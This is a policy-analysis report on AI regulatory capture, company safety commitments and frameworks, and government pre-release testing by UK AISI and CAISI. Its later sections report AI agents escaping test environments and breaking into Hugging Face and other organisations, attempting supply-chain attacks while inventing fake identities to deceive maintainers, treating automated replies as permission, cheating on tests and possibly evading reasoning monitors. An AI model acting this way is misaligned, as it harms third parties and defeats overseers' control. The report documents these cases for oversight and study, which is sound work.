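The firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later backed a new super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Birhane and colleagues report that its founders pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies. The committee does not represent every developer's views. Anthropic, for example, had supported some compulsory testing in its comment on the AI Action Plan.

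Elon Musk gave far more, $250 million, to groups supporting Trump before the 2024 election. Musk also runs car and rocket companies that depend on government decisions, so the full amount should not be counted as spending on AI policy.

People move between government and the AI industry. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI Insight Forums in 2023. The connection may have helped, but Microsoft was one of the most important companies in the field and might have got the second seat anyway.

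Birhane and colleagues found ten prominent job moves in their articles, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, an official owned part of a company while in office. Owning part of a company is a clearer conflict of interest than having worked for one, because the official stands to gain personally from a favourable decision.

Companies also fund jobs inside government, and some technical staff in congressional offices have held these posts. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that more technical expertise sometimes made an office less likely to support the most extreme kinds of regulation. This might be industry influence, or people who understand a technology might write more sensible rules for it. It is probably some of each, but no one could tell unless the offices paid for that expertise another way.

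### From company pressure to a changed text

Cédric O was France's minister for digital affairs and had a reputation as a critic of the technology industry. After leaving office, he joined Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from requirements. Two interviewees in Wei and colleagues' study raised the case independently. His attempt to influence the law is well documented, but the final Act still imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models.

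In a later case, the text of the law certainly changed. Companies called on the EU to "simplify" the AI Act, and Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the Commission took up the call uncritically before the Act was fully in force. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen also called for deregulation. In 2026, the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later. Until then, the Act does not require providers to assess these systems, gives authorities no assessment to check, and sets no penalty for a bad result.

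Companies wanted lighter rules and lighter rules followed, but the record does not show that the companies caused the change. Von der Leyen made her appeal at a summit on competitiveness, and the Commission could have proposed a delay out of concern for Europe's economy, without any prompting from companies. Showing that they caused it would require evidence of what officials intended before the companies contacted them.

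It is also unclear whether the delay was against the public interest. Carpenter suggests judging the public interest by the law itself, but the AI Act aims both to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A delay might help the first aim and harm the second. The European Parliament and the governments of the member states also changed the law themselves. If the public interest is whatever the legislature has enacted, this test can't detect cases in which companies influenced the legislature.

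The EU AI Act's stated aims work better as a yardstick for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, because the Act stayed the same while experts revised the Code. According to Birhane and colleagues, each stage of drafting weakened the Code until protections for human rights became optional. That is hard to reconcile with the Act's aim of protecting fundamental rights. Companies took part in the drafting, but so did civil society groups, and independent experts wrote the text. To prove capture, a researcher would need to match companies' requests to changes in the next draft and find out why the experts accepted them.

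### The charge that safety rules protect large developers

According to Wei and colleagues, most people who talk about regulatory capture in AI policy mean that large developers welcome strict rules because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. A safety team and lawyers cost a start-up a much larger share of its income than they cost OpenAI. Dickinson argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench the companies that already dominate it.

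Andreessen Horowitz and the AI researcher Yann LeCun have also warned of capture, and JD Vance raised a similar suspicion in Paris. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of these warnings, since the investors and companies that make them would often benefit from lighter regulation. The evidence for such warnings therefore needs close scrutiny, though the warnings could still be right.

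*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a central AI regulator would face pressure from other established interests as well as from developers. Lawyers, teachers, media companies and the healthcare industry all stand to lose if AI can do their work. A rule protecting them from competition might look like a safety rule.

The interviews partly support the charge. The former congressional staffer said that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it spends nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up. But only three of the 17 interviews touched on competition, and in two of them the expert doubted that it was a motive. One thought that developers had not yet turned their models into successful products, and so were not yet trying to keep rivals out. This was reasonable in early 2024 but is out of date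 now that the leading developers earn billions of dollars a year. The other said that the cost of complying with rules is no barrier in a business where training a model costs a billion dollars. That still makes sense for direct rivals of OpenAI, but not for a small firm that adapts someone else's model.

The companies' behaviour is also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the charge, that they support strict rules in order to cripple their rivals. *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, from the AI Now Institute, which campaigns for stronger regulation, notes that large parts of the technology industry fought SB 1047, even though the bill applied only to the largest companies and a narrow class of advanced models. Wei and colleagues found that many companies that support regulation in public are much less keen on it in private. If they expected strict rules to hurt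 their rivals, one would expect them to lobby harder for those rules in private.

Lawmakers have also tried to spare small firms through the revenue threshold in California's SB 53 and the computing threshold for the EU's strictest duties on general-purpose models. These thresholds make it difficult to argue that current laws mainly burden small competitors, although a new company that trains a very large model in Europe has to meet the same duties as Google.

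People who allege regulatory capture sometimes treat a company's approval of a rule as proof. Carpenter and Moss discuss an older example, the American limits on cotton dust in textile mills. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied, and concluded that they liked the rule because it kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that rules also survive through inertia or public support, and that Viscusi's conclusion needs far more evidence. In the closing chapter of their book, they write that the old view that powerful firms inevitably get regulators to build barriers against new entrants is increasingly hard to reconcile with reality.

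A weaker version of the charge is still plausible. Another article in ProMarket notes that the public can have a genuine reason to want a rule and companies can take advantage of that demand. Large developers may fight a strict law and then support a mild one that matches what they already do. The White House accord of 2026 could lead to this, because its signatories plan to write common standards and have suggested that its steps might later become law. Smaller companies would then have to follow standards written by their largest competitors.

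## Scoring companies against their own promises

AI companies made written commitments at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. Several groups have since looked for evidence that the companies kept them, mostly in what the companies chose to publish.

### Thirty questions about the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies: the 15 that signed the commitments in 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. For example, only Google and Inflection passed on "empowering trust and safety teams", which required a company to name such a team and show in its documents that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

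Two researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers. The whole group then settled the rest and attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. Meta, for instance, got the point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

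The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13.3%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies.

Answers to individual questions are more useful to an official than the totals. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to sell them, but only five reported safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) access to their models. The other 14 companies had some contact with officials through testimony to Congress or government purchasing, which the researchers did not count. But there was no public sign that any of them had told the government more about a model's dangers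 than it told everyone else.

Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights from theft, with 11 scoring zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, apparently because it gives the software company Palantir no marks in its summary and full marks in its results table. The commitment ranks last either way. Some of the zeros may be undeserved, since a company that explains how it guards its weights also helps thieves, and some signatories hardly develop models at all. Watermarking averaged 92%, partly because companies that don't make audio or images passed automatically.

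Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish what they did. A zero therefore means that the researchers found no public evidence that the company kept its promise, though it may have done so.

### Grading the Seoul frameworks

The Seoul promise is easier to check, because a company either published a safety framework by the February 2025 deadline or did not. The Midas Project (2025) released its grades nine days after the deadline. Ten of the 16 original signatories had not fully kept the promise, and six of those ten got an F. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-.

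ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency, cites the same tracker as showing that six companies had "fully met" the commitments. That sounds better than it was, since the Midas Project had found the risk thresholds vague at every company. Later in 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 companies with published frameworks, out of 20 that had signed by then. (METR is a research group that tests AI models.)

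In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They worked at the time for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management. Firm commitments earned higher scores than phrases like "we may consider". Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42, an Emirati company, with 24%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework.

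These scores are low, but the researchers deliberately set a standard that no AI company had yet reached. Comparing the companies with one another is fairer. A company that copied the best provision any competitor had adopted on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The newness of the field can't explain that gap, because at least one company had already adopted each of those provisions.

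The scores on individual criteria show what an official could not learn from the frameworks. Every company scored below 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk it would accept. Seven of the 12 companies did not mention internal audit. Anthropic promised an outside review roughly once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had followed its procedure without judging whether its safeguards worked, much as an auditor could under the White House accord of 2026.

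### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers more than promises. Its 37 indicators include safety tests, incidents, whistleblower policies and military work. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sent each a survey. Seven outside reviewers, including Stuart Russell and Sneha Revanur, founder of the campaign group Encode, then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. They could weigh the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

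| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety framework | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | No |
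| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

"Existential safety" means preparation for future systems that could match or exceed human abilities. Small differences in the scores mean little. OpenAI missed a C+ by two hundredths of a point, though one sentence of the index gives it a C+. Z.ai finished one hundredth ahead of Alibaba Cloud. One of the indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey.

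The institute's own views also influence the grades. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to ban developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it would be safe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models openly, because their customers can add their own safety controls. A company that considers catastrophic risk exaggerated would find it hard to get a good grade.

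Some of the findings are useful even to readers who don't share those concerns. Almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, and when outsiders do test models, the developer sometimes pays them. OpenAI disclosed that external testers finished their work only after "some period of broad internal use" of the model.

The index and SaferAI's study both rank Anthropic's framework first. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the institute took its framework indicators, and much of the evidence, from SaferAI.

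### The careful company and the fluent one

Suppose one developer tests and safeguards its models well but publishes only two pages about it, while another publishes sixty pages of firm commitments but skips tests when a launch is close. Any of these studies would probably rank the second higher. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and the Future of Life Institute says it must assume that official reports are truthful. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and press reports, so each company controls its own score.

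Companies' scores for written commitments do not always reflect their practices. In SaferAI's study, xAI tied for the top score for promising to publish its risk assessments, although it had released Grok 4 without a system card despite having committed to share test results. Meta scored slightly higher overall than Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because its framework was more explicit. AI Lab Watch, which assesses a wider range of company practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

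A low score is therefore poor evidence that a company is dangerous, but much better evidence that outsiders cannot check it. An official with only public documents can't tell a careful, secretive developer from a careless one, and would have to take either at its word.

### How the promises changed

Outsiders can check a company's promises only if they know what those promises are, and several companies have rewritten theirs. The most important change was to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

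Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old policy as a binary trigger and the new one as a set of more flexible responses. An Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also cited the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

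*Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's announcement, which mainly argued that pausing alone could make the world "less safe" because developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. This is a serious argument, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. What had changed, by the company's account, was its hope that the industry would come to agree about the risks.

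Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason that is more relevant to self-assessment. Gallagher quotes him saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Still, his account is rare evidence from inside a company that a strict promise can distort the assessment that is supposed to trigger it. The people making the assessment have a strong reason to doubt a finding of danger if it would stop the company's work.

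Softening the consequence would reduce that pressure, and so would letting someone else make the judgement. Anthropic did the first and took a step towards the second. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for regular risk reports and includes rules for their outside reviewers.

The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In the version before 3.0, Anthropic already said it might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones.

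Anthropic at least explained the change at length, and has published marked-up comparisons with the three updates that followed by May. Other companies have been less open. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two frameworks and found no clear justification for changes like these:

- **xAI** dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" throughout. A draft from February 2025 had set specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August left out. In between, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests.
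- **Google DeepMind** had set one threshold at AI that could substantially speed up AI research, for example by doubling the rate of progress seen from 2020 to 2024. The next version compares progress only with unspecified "historical rates". It also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors have already released.

Companies may have good reasons for such changes. The original threshold may have been badly chosen, for example. But unless a company explains the change, outsiders can't tell whether it fixed a mistake or weakened its commitment. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI and Meta had also weakened their pledges to pause. The reviewers objected that developers now excuse themselves from strict rules when competitors don't follow similar ones. If every company's standard depends on its competitors' standards, one company that lowers its standard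 gives the others a reason to lower theirs.

### Alleged breaches

Showing that a company has broken a promise is harder than showing that it has changed one. xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI replied that the threshold didn't apply to a model built for coding.

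Google's framework calls for new tests when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, an updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a set of reasoning puzzles, while the model it supposedly ran on had scored 31.1%. Google first said that its earlier safety evaluations covered the update. It later said that it had also run further evaluations, and that these had confirmed the model was safe to launch. Gallagher suspects that the update ran on a new model, which Google announced a week later.

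The dispute with the clearest legal stakes is about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released the same month, when SB 53 already bound the company to its own framework. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says this was the first launch OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. This was cautious, but it brought extra duties under the framework.

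Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026) reported an allegation by the Midas Project. *Fortune* later changed the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

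OpenAI said it was complying with the law and that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It conceded the wording was "ambiguous", but said the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. It had tried to make this clear in the system card. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, did not find the framework ambiguous.

OpenAI's interpretation may be what it always intended. But OpenAI also says that it has no robust way to measure whether a model can act on its own for long periods. The safeguards would then depend on a condition that nobody can reliably test, and an outsider could hardly ever prove that OpenAI should have applied them. No independent body settles such disputes before a release. California's attorney general could bring a case afterwards, but would first have to establish what OpenAI's document meant.

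A similar argument followed in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, told Fortune (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026) that a model OpenAI was using internally seemed to meet the framework's definition of "Critical" for cybersecurity. The framework requires safeguards at that level before development can continue, so the requirement would have covered OpenAI's internal work as well as its products. Calvin relied on his reading of the framework and public information about the attack, while OpenAI had the model and the test results.

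## Testing by government institutes

Developers let two government bodies, UK AISI and CAISI in the United States, run models before release. This puts them in a better position to dispute a company's rating of its own model than other outsiders, who usually have only published documents to argue from. Both bodies started in 2023 as their countries' AI Safety Institutes. CAISI recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

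### How the institutes get the models

Both institutes depend on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the American institute since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes these five companies as all the major American labs, but that list omits Meta.

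CAISI announced in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently give it versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. The announcement does not mention a minimum test period, a duty to publish results or a penalty for companies that withdraw.

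UK AISI has similar arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. As a "trusted testing partner", it can switch off a developer's cyber classifiers, the filters that block requests for help with hacking. It also tests developers' safeguards by trying to get round them. By December 2025 it had found a way round the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time its testers needed to find a general bypass had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations.

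Testers can study an open-weight model without the developer's agreement, because anyone can download it. In July 2026, UK AISI found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. UK AISI still has to ask developers for access to the strongest closed models.

The two institutes differ most in money and openness. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, which would be roughly $80 million, according to the Associated Press' *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. UK AISI had more than 30 researchers on its technical team in May 2024 and has probably grown since. CAISI has lost staff, and two directors left in 2026. The first, Collin Burns, had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI and gave up Anthropic shares to take the job. He held it for four days and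 left after White House officials reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic. If experience at a developer disqualifies people, the government will have few candidates who know how these models work.

UK AISI regularly publishes results on its website, including unflattering ones about its partners' models. CAISI's public reports on the safety of certain systems stopped suddenly, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had since asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials there could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The AP report gives no example of a changed finding, but outsiders could not spot one without published results.

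### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to set up two things:

- **A classified benchmarking process** to measure models' hacking abilities and set the threshold at which one becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.
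- **A voluntary framework** under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The order provides for access "up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, though news reports often describe this as 30 days before release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a company could take part by offering two days. The order does not require the company to wait for the result. The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that was dangerous solely because it could help make a biological weapon would not meet it.

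The order also says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. This is a little narrower than a ban on licensing, because Congress could still pass a law requiring a licence.

Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the order on 21 May. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) cites reports that he postponed it after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, and PBS noted that the 30-day limit was shorter than some in the industry had expected. The postponement is stronger evidence of capture than a shared argument, because officials had a text ready before the calls. However, Trump may have objected to the draft without any prompting.

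The framework was ready by the August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House planned to share the details only with participating companies. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared, and there was no sign by December that the White House had released it.

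The framework's contents are known only from people briefed at the White House, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). They said it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies would review the models in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them.

Keeping test questions secret makes sense because a developer could otherwise train a model to pass. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a chemistry test with CAISI, made this point in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. That risk doesn't justify hiding the rules for who gets tested and what happens next. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that a classified threshold would let the government widen or narrow its reviews without telling anyone. It also asked whether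 officials might use the review period to extract concessions from developers, so the secrecy could hurt companies as well as the public.

| Arrangement | Who makes the assessment | Who can check it, and with what access | What follows if it is false or the result is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's agreements | UK AISI, on models that developers supply | Readers of the results it publishes | Warnings to the developer and the public; no power to delay a release |
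| CAISI's agreements | CAISI, sometimes with other agencies | Other agencies' experts; the public sees little | Feedback to the developer; no power to delay a release |
| Framework under the June 2026 order | The NSA director decides whether a model is covered; officials from several agencies review it | Participating companies see the rules; the benchmark is classified | The order creates no power to delay a release |

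### What governments found out for themselves

Some of the institutes' findings were new to the developers. In July 2025 CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI had done its own security testing, but CAISI found two flaws that the company did not know about. CAISI at first thought that attackers could not exploit them. It then combined them with another type of attack and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) acknowledges that an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

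UK AISI's best-documented results are on hacking. It gives models 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, then tests them on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that take many steps to break into. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the expert tasks and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 68.6%. The ranges better test whether a model could carry out a whole attack. One has 32 steps and would take a skilled person about 20 hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts.

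A few months later UK AISI had a much harder range, called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. SpecterOps, an American security firm, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find. The model had to gain administrative control of the research systems. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

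The results came out in December:

| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts and also reports that a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than the testers had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the developer's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and the network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations use. The test shows a large change between two generations of models, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but given these limits it doesn't show that Astra could break into any well-defended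 company.

At those prices, twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000, but the range took five months to build. A testing institute's main expense is probably staff who can design tests that a frontier model won't solve at once, which makes CAISI's small budget and staff losses more serious.

Britain could also act on the result without OpenAI's help. The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences and to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as out of date. A government can give such a warning even when it has no power over the model.

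### The tests that reached real people

UK AISI discovered by accident that, in 10 of 122 test runs, a model had taken unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its own test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had been using seven models to compare two cyber ranges. It had left internet access on so that the models could download tools, and had switched the cyber classifiers off.

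The investigators counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. The difference is less informative than it looks because the runs were not independent: one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that only human vigilance had prevented it in several cases. The institute could not say how far the agents understood that their targets were real. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the model to believe that it could not solve the task without going outside its limits.

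The episode is a fair reason not to assume that government testers are safer than companies. The behaviour went on from 25 to 28 July before general security monitoring caught it, and UK AISI conceded that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It stopped the runs within about an hour of learning of the behaviour, published the details, and said it would ask METR for an independent review. It later ran Zero Energy without internet access.

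### Astra's system card and the British test

UK AISI also tested whether GPT-6 Astra would do something similar, this time in a simulation and before the model's release. Although the instructions limited the test to certain targets, Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. If each model had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48, which would mean 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol.

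OpenAI published *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, and UK AISI published its results on 28 September. Some of the OpenAI figures below come from *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an account of the evidence by the security company Socket.

| Question | OpenAI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Does Astra break rules more often than GPT-5.6 Sol? | Less often: 34 serious flags against 73, in a simulation of 54,218 tasks | More often: outside attacks in 29.2% of runs against 6.3% |
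| What did the violations look like? | Using a login credential to read private messages; bypassing a safeguard on live software | Creating fake identities; deceiving developers; attacking software outside the test's limits |
| Did anything get worse in the company's own results? | Yes: Astra had more flags for searching for credentials, despite fewer overall | Not applicable |
| Does Astra respect a request to stay within limits? | The lack of observed failures does not prove reliability in every setting | It still attacked occasionally after testers made the limits more explicit |
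| Might the model behave differently because it notices the test? | Yes, the card lists this as a concern | Yes, this is the main limitation of the results |
| Can monitoring catch it? | Astra could evade monitoring of its reasoning under adversarial conditions | Monitoring may be needed, but could become less reliable as models improve |

Both findings in the first row can be true, although they appear to conflict. OpenAI counted serious violations across a very large number of tasks and found about one for every 1,600. UK AISI put the model in a situation where a particular kind of attack was possible and might help it succeed. The two rates measure different things, so they should not be compared directly. The important result is that the two tests rank the models in opposite order. An official who had read only OpenAI's summary, that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate restrictions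 overall, would have wrongly expected Astra to behave better in the British test.

Astra also often sent a request for permission before it attacked. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never sent such a request. An overall rate of violations would not show this difference, which matters to anyone deciding how a person should supervise such a system.

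OpenAI's account deserves some credit. On 9 September, before the British results came out, the company expanded the card's discussion of its limitations, including the warning about reliability. OpenAI and the British testers also broadly agree on Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI's own investigation concluded that Astra met the company's "Critical" threshold, and Astra's later success on Zero Energy makes that rating look reasonable, although Zero Energy tested different skills. The British test added the most information where OpenAI's overall result was reassuring.

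### What still depends on the company

A developer can refuse access, or offer it to one government and not another. UK AISI had already tested Mythos when the European Commission was still meeting with Anthropic about getting access. Congress has not passed the bills that would give CAISI permanent legal standing. Still, voluntary access has continued through serious conflict. After the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, Anthropic renegotiated its agreement with CAISI while two lawsuits were unresolved.

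The company also supplies the model being tested. If officials examine an early version, their results may not apply to the released product, which is presumably why the White House encouraged companies to share models as close to release as possible. Even with the right version, a short test can miss a lot. UK AISI has found that giving models more computing power during a test changes how capable they appear, and it described its Zero Energy results as a minimum. It has also found models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. A developer that has had the model and its training records for months can investigate such problems for longer than an outside tester with 30 days.

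UK AISI published damaging results about Anthropic and OpenAI models while it was working with both companies, so its record gives little support to the concern that an institute will soften its findings when it needs a company's goodwill. However, outsiders can't tell what it chose not to publish. In the American case, the secrecy appears to come at least partly from the government, since the White House decided to keep the framework private.

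Compulsory access would solve the problem of developers refusing tests, but governments would still need testers to learn anything from it. The EU has had the power to demand access to models since August 2026, but by December Britain's voluntary system had produced far more published results because of the skill Britain has built up since 2023. Legal powers would matter most if a developer refused access or released a model despite a bad result.

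Astra was nearly such a case. UK AISI tested it before release and found that it attacked outside targets more often than its predecessors, but had no power to delay the release. OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September. UK AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block the behaviour, but OpenAI can change them after the government's test.

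## What the incidents of 2026 showed about self-reporting

Several times in 2026, AI agents in training or internal testing got into other organisations' computers. Officials could not observe the tests, so they depended on the developer or a victim to notice the intrusions and report them.

| Case | When it happened | Who found it | Who told those affected | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
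| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI made the link to its agents on 20 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September | Australia's prime minister, later in September |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | From April | – | – | Anthropic on 30 July |
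| Four chatbots, including Google's Gemini, plan attacks for undercover officials | Spring | The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) | The GAO, which printed the companies' replies | The GAO, in late 2026 |

The other cases began inside the companies, but the last came from a government test of products already on sale, so officials did not need the companies' help to discover it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

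In July, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, with some of its usual safeguards off. Agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems using passwords they found online and security flaws.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes three earlier warnings:

1. **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission.
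2. **27 June.** A monitoring tool noticed suspicious scanning, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it.
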